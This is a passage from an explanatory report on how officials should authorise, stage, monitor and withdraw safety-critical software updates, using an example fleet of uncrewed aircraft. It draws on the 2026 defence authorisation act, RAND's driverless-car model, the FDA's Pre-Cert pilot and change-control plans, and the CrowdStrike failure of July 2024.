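Officials have had little personal reason to hurry. According to Carroll, they answer for security breaches, but no mechanism has made them answer for the consequences of a delay. They can therefore ask for more documents without risk to themselves, even when the delay endangers the people waiting for the software.

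Congress tried to change this in the defence authorisation act for 2026, which the president signed on 18 December 2025. Akin Gump's *Cyber Protections Set to Advance in Must-Pass Defense Legislation* (2025), a law firm's summary of the final bill, sets out what section 1521 requires of the Department of Defense:

- mandatory timelines for the ATO process
- faster review, and a right of appeal, when an authorisation is late
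- a procedure for referring stalled cases upwards, with strict time limits and written reasons for any delay
- reports to Congress twice a year until 2031 on approvals, refusals, delays and the qualifications of the staff

If the department measures delays consistently, these reports could provide the baseline that Carroll could not find. Carroll considers this the only reform that directly changes what officials are accountable for, but it is too early to know whether the reform will change their behaviour.

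The Congressional Research Service (2026) quotes the law's timelines as applying to "cloud-hosted platforms, services, and applications". They might cover a cloud service that distributes the example fleet's updates, but probably not the software aboard the aircraft. That section of the law sets no deadline for safety approvals, which are separate from ATOs.

Written reasons would be useful for safety approvals too. If the stated reason is "The simulator has no gliders, and the new version will be ready on 3 March" rather than "Under review", the operator knows what is missing and others can judge whether it is worth the wait.

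### The cost of a month's delay

Suppose the fleet flies about 33,300 hours a month and has a known fault that causes 2 dangerous failures per 100,000 flight hours. Each month of delay would then lead to about 0.67 dangerous failures on average.

A repair is ready, but a full review would take a month. Releasing the repair now would remove the old fault but might introduce a new one that causes 1 dangerous failure per 10,000 hours, or 3.3 a month. Suppose also that the review would catch the new fault, and that without the review, aircraft would fly with the fault for a month before engineers found and removed it.

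If p is the chance that the repair introduces the new fault, releasing it now causes 3.3p failures on average. Waiting causes 0.67, so immediate release causes fewer failures on average only if p is below 20%.

The general formula is:

break-even p = (K × T) / (N × D × q)

K is the failure rate of the known fault, and T is how long the review takes. N is the failure rate of the new fault, D is how long aircraft would fly with it before it was removed, and q is the share of new faults that the review would catch. Fleet size makes no difference because it multiplies both sides equally.

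With the other assumptions unchanged, the break-even chance varies with the two failure rates as follows:

| Known fault | Cost of a month's wait | New fault: 1 per 100,000 hours | New fault: 1 per 10,000 hours | New fault: 1 per 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per million hours | 0.03 failures | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 2 per 100,000 hours | 0.67 failures | Release is always better | 20% | 2% |
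| 1 per 10,000 hours | 3.3 failures | Release is always better | 100% | 10% |

The other inputs matter as much. If the new fault would stay in service for three months instead of one, the break-even chance falls from 20% to about 7%. If the review would catch only half of such faults, it rises to 40%, because waiting then gives less protection. If the operator can cut the review to a week, the break-even chance falls below 5%, which weakens the case for skipping the review.

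The case for release is stronger if the operator can go back to the old version. If the operator did so after the first failure caused by the new fault, the break-even chance would rise to about 46%, even though the old fault would return for the rest of the month. This assumes that somebody notices the failure and identifies its cause at once.

Both of the official's choices so far keep the aircraft flying, but the known fault causes failures at 200 times the tolerated rate, so perhaps they should be grounded. Grounding them for a month would prevent all the expected failures and cost the operator a month's business. The official could also confine them to the nearly empty airspace considered earlier, where 1 dangerous failure in 10,000 ends in a collision instead of 1 in 100. This would reduce the expected number of collisions during the wait from 0.0067 to 0.000067. The case for a rushed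 repair is much stronger when stopping the system is itself dangerous, as with a ventilator that a patient needs to breathe.

### Faster attackers

The calculation treats the known fault's failure rate as constant. That is reasonable for a fault that depends on traffic or weather, but attackers look for security flaws deliberately. A published repair can help them, because they can compare the old and new code to locate the flaw. If publication raises the weekly chance of a successful attack from 0.1% to 2%, the risk over a four-week wait rises from 0.4% to nearly 8%.

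On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers were combining freely available hacking tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to models. The tools work faster than people, search exhaustively and cost little to run. They can find in minutes a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

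Defenders are finding flaws faster too. Earlier that month, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that Linux kernel developers had patched more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in a month. If the fleet's aircraft ran Linux and an engineer spent an hour on each patch, the work would occupy about six people full time. Many of the patches would be for parts of Linux the aircraft don't use, so the operator could sort them with automated tools and have engineers work only on the relevant ones.

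The NCSC's account supports quick security repairs, but it does not show that every approval should be quick. For example, it gives no reason to rush a change to the rules aircraft use to avoid each other. The agency found that attackers were not exploiting new kinds of weakness, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The attacks were also easy to detect, though future tools might be stealthier. If the operator can block access to a vulnerable component, engineers gain time to test its repair.

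### Where the arithmetic misleads

The official rarely knows p precisely. If 3 of the operator's last 30 urgent repairs introduced a dangerous fault, the best estimate is 10%, which favours immediate release. But the true figure could plausibly be from 2% to 27%, so the official cannot tell from this record whether it is below the 20% break-even point. Automated review may also be weaker here than its usual results suggest, because AI reviewers are less likely to catch a bug in a bug fix than in other changes.

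The severity of the new fault is also uncertain, and rare severe faults can account for most of the average failure rate. Suppose a new fault has a 90% chance of causing 1 failure per 10,000 hours and a 10% chance of causing 1 per 100. The average rate is nearly 11 times higher than in the main example, and the break-even chance drops from 20% to less than 2%. An operator who considered only the most likely fault would release far too readily.

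An average also doesn't show whether failures happen separately or together. The known fault affects one aircraft at a time, but a new fault introduced by a rushed repair might affect them all at once, for example by mishandling a particular date. On average, about 46 of the fleet's aircraft are in the air at once. If the repair had a 1% chance of disabling collision avoidance on all of them, it would cause 0.46 failures on average, fewer than the 0.67 from waiting. An official might still reasonably choose to wait, accepting the slightly higher average to avoid a small chance of leaving 46 aircraft unprotected, especially if many of them were over the same city.

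Authorising a repair on weaker evidence can cause permanent harm, and so can delaying it. A fatal collision could result from the old fault or from a new one introduced by the repair. An attacker who copies secret data during a delay keeps it after the repair. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Board proposed skipping security compliance before authorisation and making suppliers pay if something went wrong. Carroll rejects this for military and intelligence systems because a fine cannot recover secrets or restore lives.

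Counting failures also ignores how many people might die in each one, and who they are. Suppose the old fault endangers gliders with one person aboard, while the new one would endanger airliners with 150. If the official counts people instead of failures, and each failure is equally likely to end in a collision, the break-even chance drops from 20% to about 0.13%. The operator gains from keeping the aircraft flying, but the people at risk are in other aircraft and may gain nothing. The operator also benefits from a low estimate of p, so somebody else should check it.

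### RAND's model of early driverless cars

The best-known calculation in favour of early release concerns driverless cars. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the US research organisation RAND compared allowing the cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. They modelled 500 scenarios, varying when the cars arrived, how quickly people adopted them and how quickly the cars improved.

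The 10% policy could save thousands of lives over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*. The policy did better than waiting in nearly all short-term scenarios and every long-term one. According to RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), a key assumption was that putting the cars on the road would make them improve faster.

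A simplified example shows how much can depend on that assumption. Suppose human drivers would cause 3,500 deaths a year in the traffic that driverless cars could take over. Cars that are 10% safer would save 350 lives a year, and cars that are 90% safer would save 3,150. If releasing the 10% safer cars now produces the 90% safer cars after 10 years, and waiting produces them after 15, early release saves 19,250 more lives over 15 years. If the 90% safer cars would arrive after 10 years either way, the advantage falls to 3,500. Developers who can learn nearly as much from simulation, or from cars with a human safety driver, have a weaker case for early release.

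Another objection is that it would be hard to tell when the cars had become 10% safer. Cars with a death rate 10% below the 2013 US rate would have to drive about 25 billion miles, with about 240 deaths, to have a 50% chance of showing with 95% confidence that they were safer than human drivers. Waymo's fleet would take about 120 years to drive that far at its spring 2026 rate.

Early accidents can also slow adoption. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The car hit her, stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits, partly because the state said the company had withheld video of the dragging. Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide and changed the software in all 950 of its cars. Its owner, General Motors, ended funding for the robotaxi business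 in December 2024.

Waymo later reported an 82% reduction in injury crashes, which shows that driverless cars can far exceed the 10% threshold, at least on the roads where Waymo operates. But the company expanded one mapped area at a time, so its record does not show what would have happened if regulators had allowed widespread use at that threshold. Its cars still drive less than 0.01% of US miles, so any lives saved so far are few compared with the totals in RAND's model.

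### Urgent fixes, new functions and first authorisations

Fast authorisation is easiest to justify for an urgent fix, because the danger already exists and the operator may have records of how often it causes failures. The official can compare that failure rate with the risk of the repair. The fix should change as little as possible, since a small change is easier to examine and reverse. While engineers complete the review, the operator can reduce the danger with a temporary restriction.

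A new function usually removes no existing danger. If an update saves fuel by choosing shorter routes, K in the formula and the break-even chance are both zero. Delay costs the operator money, and the authority may decide that the savings justify some risk, but it can't call early release the safer choice. But a function that lets the aircraft detect gliders reduces a known danger, so the official can treat it like a fix.

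Operators may combine an urgent repair with a new feature. If an update repairs a serious fault and also adds a route planner, the official has an urgent reason to approve the planner without a full review. The official should ask for the repair as a separate release. If the engineers cannot separate the two, the official should weigh the risks of both changes against the benefit of the repair.

For a first authorisation, the harm from delay depends on what people use in the meantime. RAND could make a strong case against waiting because human drivers in the United States kill tens of thousands of people a year. The example fleet would replace crewed cargo flights, which kill far fewer people, so waiting would lead to few extra deaths even if the new aircraft were safer. In a war, a late authorisation could do great harm by leaving soldiers without a working defence.

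A first authorisation also has no service record behind it, so the official knows less about the new system than about an update to a familiar one. Carroll argues that for systems that can be updated in the field, fixing vulnerabilities after release can carry less risk than delaying an important capability. This argument is more convincing for a logistics program than for aircraft that may share one undiscovered fault. If the need is urgent, the official can authorise ten aircraft in remote airspace instead of 200 everywhere, which provides some of the benefit early and puts fewer people at risk.

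## Set rules for updates, monitoring and withdrawal

An official who authorises the example fleet, or only ten of its aircraft, cannot personally study every weekly update. The authorisation must therefore specify in advance which updates may go out without a new decision, what the operator must monitor in service, and what would ground the aircraft.

### Sort updates by what they can affect

The size of an update is a poor guide to its danger. Changing one number could halve the distance at which an aircraft starts to turn, while changing 5,000 lines might only rearrange the maintenance reports. The official should ask what the update could affect if it were wrong. For a fleet with a guard, the classes might be:

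| What the update can affect | Example | What the operator needs before release |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that the aircraft use in flight | Layout of maintenance reports | Automated checks |
| The main avoidance software, within limits the official has approved | A slightly smaller detour around slow traffic | Automated checks, including 3,000 simulated encounters without failure |
| The main software, outside those limits | A new way of choosing between a climb and a turn | Analysis by safety engineers and the official's approval |
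| The guard, its sensors or its processor | A new radio receiver | A repeated proof, outside review and the official's approval |
| The means of judging updates | A new specification, simulator or list of permitted changes | Outside review and the official's approval |

The guard lowers the main software's target to one that the pipeline can test, and only this makes it reasonable to change that software on automated evidence alone. Without a guard, every change to the avoidance software would need separate approval.

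Even for updates in the harmless-looking class, the operator has to show that the reporting program cannot write to the flight computer or slow it down. A tool can help by tracing which files and processors an update touches. The operator could let the tool move an update into a stricter class, but only a person should move one into a looser class.

### Assessing the developer: the Pre-Cert pilot

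The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has tried two ways of handling frequent updates. Normally a manufacturer needs a new review for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. The FDA launched the Pre-Cert pilot in July 2017 to explore whether it could assess a developer thoroughly and then review that developer's products more lightly.

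Nine companies took part, because collecting the same information from ten would have required extra approval under a law on government paperwork. FDA staff appraised each company's "culture of quality" in areas including leadership, risk management, testing and change control. They also gathered 250 performance measures and sorted them into nine categories, including defects, complaints, security and rollbacks (returns to an earlier version). Staff learned more from measures of how well a company's processes worked than from its written procedures alone.

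The FDA concluded in its final report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), that the approach was impractical under existing law. Some reasons were purely legal. For example, the FDA could not require participants to supply extra information, and special rules written for one participant's device would also have applied to similar devices from companies outside the pilot.

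Other reasons would remain even if the law changed. The FDA found that appraising a company could not replace reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices. It could not yet identify even the low-risk devices for which an appraisal alone would be enough. When reviewers received a short summary of an appraisal instead of the usual documents, the summary raised more questions than it answered.

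The pilot cannot show whether well-run companies make safer devices, because few devices qualified and the early appraisals had no fixed criteria. But its finding about individual products is a problem for anyone who wants to certify "the people and the process", as Rise8 complained some military leaders wanted to do. A software factory's good record is a reason to expect that it will test the next update, but a much weaker reason to believe that the update will turn an aircraft the right way.

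### Approving changes and their tests in advance

In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to accept a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). The manufacturer describes future changes when it applies to sell the device, and the FDA reviews the plan and the device together. Changes that follow the plan then need no new application. The FDA's guidance of December 2024, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, covers devices that use AI and divides a plan into three parts:

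- The description of modifications lists a limited number of specific changes, how often they will happen, and whether people or software will make them.
- The modification protocol sets out the data, the retraining methods, the tests with their pass marks, and the way updates will reach users.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

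If a change fails its tests, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release the change. It may retest only if an investigation shows that the cause was unrelated to the plan. Repeated attempts weaken any test. Software with a 5% chance of passing by luck has a 23% chance of passing at least once in five tries.

The FDA also wants manufacturers to compare each new version with both the previous version and the original. Suppose an alarm detects 95% of emergencies, and each update may be one percentage point worse than the version before it. After ten updates, the alarm could detect only 85%, even though every update passed the comparison with the previous version. The fleet's official should ask for the same two comparisons.

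Hypothetical examples in the guidance show how narrow a plan is meant to be. In one, a manufacturer makes software that recommends ventilator settings, and its plan allows it to retrain the software for patients with a particular condition. The manufacturer then judges the results against a different reference standard from the one in the plan, so it needs a new application even though the plan covered the retraining. The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that departs from an authorised plan may be selling its device illegally, and the FDA can seek to have the device seized.

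One example is Fibresolve, software that helps doctors diagnose a lung disease. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the updated version had to meet the same accuracy targets as the original, on data from patients not used in its training. The developers also had to check that the update did no worse than the previous version in subgroups of patients.

The FDA's current edition of the guidance, from August 2025, keeps the three parts. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that it does not give blanket permission for software that keeps learning by itself, new uses or unrestricted replacement of the model. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* also lists final guidance on such plans for medical devices in general.

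Other regulators are adopting the idea. In August 2026 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum published *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026). It limits changes to the software's original intended use, and manufacturers will usually need new authorisation to revise the plan itself, as Al-Faruque (2026) reports in *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*. The EU's AI Act makes a similar exception for changes the provider defined during the first assessment. It does not specify how detailed the definition must be, according to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*.

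*Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that only 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 had a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). Of those plans, 72% included all four elements the researchers looked for. The researchers worked from FDA databases, so some of the missing elements may exist in documents they did not see. They called the low use a "missed opportunity" and could not identify why more manufacturers were not using the plans.

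For the example fleet, the official could approve a plan that lets the operator shorten the detour around slow traffic to no less than 1,500 metres, provided it runs a named set of tests each time. The operator would need new approval for a detour of 1,400 metres, or for one of 1,600 metres tested in a different simulator.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

An update plan protects people only from the updates it covers. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty file that crashed "millions of Windows devices" (The Hacker News, 2024). The company had careful rules for releasing code but did not apply them to this file because it contained data rather than code.

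CrowdStrike's product watches for attacks from inside the Windows kernel, where an error can stop the whole computer. CrowdStrike put new code through automated and manual tests, then released it to its own computers, then to early adopters and finally to everyone else. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Data files describing suspicious behaviour went out much faster, to keep up with attackers, and CrowdStrike relied mainly on an automated validator to check them.

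CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how the failure came about:

1. In February 2024 a new version of the product introduced a new type of data. Its definition had 21 fields, but the code supplied only 20 values to compare with them.
2. For months, every file had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the program never needed the missing value.
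3. On 19 July CrowdStrike released a file with a specific pattern in the 21st field. The validator compared the file with the definition, found 21 fields in both and passed it.
4. Computers that received the file tried to read a 21st value, went past the end of the list in memory and crashed.

The validator checked that the file matched its definition, but not that the program could process it. CrowdStrike's other favourable evidence didn't test the 21st field either, because all 12 automated test cases and the files in four earlier releases had a wildcard there. In its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company said it released the file because of the tests in March, its trust in the validator and the earlier successful releases. The fleet's operator could easily give the same three reasons for a weekly update.

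The file reached so many computers because CrowdStrike did not release data files in stages, and customers could not hold them back as they could new code. Any affected computer that was online could receive the file from 04:09 UTC. CrowdStrike withdrew it 78 minutes later, which protected computers that had been switched off. But many of the crashed computers could not run long enough to fetch the correction, so people had to repair them by hand. The number of computers online did not return to about 99% of its usual level until 29 July.

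The company then corrected the number of values, added checks to the validator and wrote tests that put a specific pattern in each field. It now tests every new file, releases files in stages and lets customers control when they receive them. It also hired two outside companies to review the code. Perhaps the most valuable change was a few lines in the program itself, which now checks that a value exists before reading it. This prevents the same kind of crash even if another bad file gets past the validator. Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) now requires its security partners to release updates gradually and monitor the results.

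The fleet's operator should classify data by the same rule as code, because errors in data can also be dangerous. For example, a wrong figure in a table of climb rates for different aircraft could lead the software to order a climb that an aircraft cannot make.

### Staged release and rollback

Staging works well against a fault like CrowdStrike's. The affected computers crashed soon after they received the file, so a first stage of 1,000 machines would probably have exposed the fault within minutes. A dangerous fault in collision avoidance may stay hidden for much longer.

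Suppose the operator sends each weekly update to 2 aircraft for a day, then to 20 aircraft for two days, then to all 200 for the rest of the week. The last column shows how often the software would have to fail for the stage to have a 95% chance of revealing it:

| Stage | Flight hours | Expected encounters | Failure rate that would probably show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 aircraft, 1 day | 11 | 0.1 | 1 in 4 hours |
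| 20 aircraft, 2 days | 219 | 2 | 1 in 73 hours |
| 200 aircraft, 4 days | 4,380 | 44 | 1 in 1,460 hours |

If an update disabled collision avoidance completely, sending it to the whole fleet at once would lead to about 33 unprotected encounters in three days. Releasing it in stages would cut that to about two. But the first stage, with two aircraft, would probably end before either had met any traffic, so the operator would learn only that the software starts and keeps running.

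The official should therefore set the length of a stage in encounters instead of days. Twenty aircraft take about four weeks to have 30 encounters with other aircraft. Even 30 encounters without a failure would rule out only software that fails more than about once in ten encounters. An operator who wants that much evidence from the early stages has to release avoidance updates monthly instead of weekly.

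Several other rules follow from the way the CrowdStrike release went wrong and from the nature of aircraft:

- The early stages must include every hardware version and every kind of route before the whole fleet gets the update.
- The release stops unless good results arrive. If an aircraft sends no data, the operator treats that as a failure.
- Engineers test the old and new versions against each other, because staging puts both in the air together. Two aircraft with different versions might turn towards the same side.
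- Each aircraft keeps the previous version and a small separate program that can restore it even if the new version will not start.
- Aircraft change versions only on the ground, and engineers rehearse the return to the old version. They also check that it can read any data the new version has saved.
- An urgent repair may go through shorter stages, but it does not skip them.

The FDA similarly asks manufacturers whether their plans include criteria for returning devices to an earlier version. The fleet's official should insist on written criteria, since a manager who has just announced a feature may be slow to admit that it must be withdrawn.

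### Indicators that test the safety case

Staging compares a new version with an old one, so it cannot reveal a false assumption behind both. For this the operator needs safety performance indicators, which are measures that test the assurance case's assumptions in service. Each has an expected value and a limit that triggers action. For the example fleet they might include:

| Assumption in the safety case | Indicator | Expected value | Limit |
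|---|---|---|---|
| Each aircraft has one encounter in 100 flight hours | Encounters across the fleet | 77 a week | 105 in a week |
| The main software fails in at most 1 encounter in 1,000 | Encounters in which the guard had to step in | At most 4 a year | 3 in four weeks |
| All nearby aircraft transmit their positions | Aircraft on ground radar with no radio signal | Almost none | 1 |
| The software reacts to a new position within half a second | Slowest reaction | Under 0.4 seconds | 0.5 seconds |

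The guard's interventions are especially useful because they reveal failures of the main software that did no harm. If the main software only just meets its limit, at least three interventions would occur in about one four-week period in 250. If it fails in 1 encounter in 100, the chance of at least three interventions is 59% in any four-week period, and the chance of this happening within twelve weeks is 93%. An engineer has to replay each intervention to decide whether it was necessary. The count doesn't measure flaws in the guard itself.

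Ordinary computer monitoring cannot replace these indicators, because a learned component may become less accurate as conditions change while its use of memory and processor time looks normal (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026). *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* reviews 44 studies of ways to monitor and audit AI systems in use. The reviewers often disagreed at first about which studies to include, so the boundaries of the review are somewhat arbitrary. Many of the studies proposed designs or prototypes, but fewer tested them in realistic service, and the mechanisms rarely connected a warning to a person who had to act on it. The fleet's official can avoid this problem by requiring a named person and a deadline for every indicator.

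An indicator also tests only assumptions that somebody has written down. Burton and McDermid (2023), in *Closing the gaps*, ask which indicators regulators should use to decide when a system needs correction. They point out that a system cannot recognise what its own model leaves out, so finding those gaps requires measures outside it. For example, ground radar can show a glider that the aircraft never detected. The operator should also count events that nobody can explain, even when all the indicators look normal.

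### How long a dangerous fleet can look safe

Suppose the software actually fails dangerously once in a million flight hours, ten times the tolerated rate. The first failure would then come after 2.5 years on average, or about 130 updates. For other rates:

| True rate of dangerous failures | Average wait for the first | Updates released by then | Chance of a year with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 hours | 9 days | 1 | Almost zero |
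| 1 in 100,000 | 3 months | 13 | 2% |
| 1 in 1 million | 2.5 years | 130 | 67% |
| 1 in 10 million (tolerated) | 25 years | 1,300 | 96% |

These waits assume that somebody notices every dangerous failure. Only 1 in 100 ends in a collision, so an operator who counted collisions alone would wait 250 years on average for the first sign that the rate was 1 in a million. If monitoring recognises half of the dangerous failures, the average wait is five years.

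A year without a dangerous failure therefore provides little reassurance, but even one failure is important evidence. Suppose the official initially sees a 10% chance that the rate is 1 in a million and a 90% chance that it is 1 in 10 million. After a year without a dangerous failure, the probability of the higher rate falls only to about 7%. After a year with at least one, it rises to about 48%.

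Counting near misses could shorten the wait. If the fleet had 100 near misses for every dangerous failure, it would have 40 near misses a year at the dangerous rate and 4 at the tolerated one. The difference would be obvious within a few months. But this works only if near misses and dangerous failures rise and fall together.

Clear warnings sometimes precede a serious failure. The day before the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, MCAS repeatedly pushed down the nose of the same aircraft, from the same cause, but the crew recovered control. There was no such warning before the CrowdStrike failure. Earlier files worked normally for months because none of them used the 21st field, and the first file that did crashed the computers.

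The operator can plant faults to test whether near misses give warning of danger. Suppose engineers plant 40 dangerous faults in simulation and count the near misses each one causes. If near misses at least double for 30 of the faults, they give warning of roughly three-quarters of the kinds of fault planted (the likely range is 59% to 87%). The other ten show which dangers could grow without a large rise in near misses, so the official should not accept a fall in near misses as proof that the fleet has become safer.

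### A withdrawal rule

After the first MAX crash, the FAA let the aircraft keep flying and reminded pilots how to respond to the fault. In December 2018 an internal FAA analysis estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its life without a design fix. The agency grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019, three days after the second crash. A limit agreed before the aircraft entered service would at least have forced somebody to justify in writing the decision to keep it flying.

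A usable rule names the trigger, the person who acts, the deadline and the state to which the system returns. The example fleet's rule might be:

| Trigger | Who acts | Deadline | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dangerous failure, or a serious event that nobody can explain | Duty safety officer | Ten minutes to stop takeoffs, one hour to land the fleet | All aircraft land at prepared sites |
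| The guard has to step in three times in four weeks | Duty safety officer | The same day | Releases stop, and aircraft return to the last version that met the limit |
| Ground radar shows an aircraft with no radio signal | Duty safety officer | One hour | The fleet leaves that airspace |
| An aircraft sends no monitoring data for a day | Automatic check | Before its next takeoff | That aircraft stays on the ground |
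| A pipeline check misses planted faults that it used to catch | Outside assessor | Before the next release | Updates stop, and the fleet flies on with its current version |

Stopping flights should be easier than restarting them. The duty safety officer needs no permission to land the fleet and must not report to the manager who runs the flights. Only the authorising official may let the aircraft fly again. Grounding the fleet after a dangerous failure is a strict rule, but it will disrupt the operator very rarely if the software meets its target. Unexplained events will probably be more frequent, and the operator may be tempted to call them explained, so an outsider with the raw data should check its explanations.

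The deadline matters because the fleet has about 11 encounters a day. If a fault disabled collision avoidance on every aircraft, the fleet would average five or six unprotected encounters during a 12-hour wait for a morning meeting, but fewer than one if all aircraft landed within an hour.

The safe state needs as much planning as the trigger. When a cATO ends, the system may go back to its earlier authorisation, but the aircraft already flying still have to land safely. About 46 of the fleet's aircraft are in the air at any time, so the landing sites need room for all of them at short notice. The guard should stay on during the descent. If the guard itself may be faulty, air traffic controllers have to keep other aircraft out of the way. The operator should rehearse a full recall before the fleet enters service and measure how long the last aircraft takes to land, because an aircraft two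 hours from the nearest site cannot meet a one-hour deadline.

Before the fleet flies again, engineers should reproduce the failure in simulation, show that the repair prevents it and look for the same mistake elsewhere. They also have to correct any part of the safety case that the failure contradicted. A month of flying without a repeat would be very weak evidence that the repair worked. If engineers cannot reproduce the failure, the official should let the aircraft fly only where a repeat could not endanger anyone.
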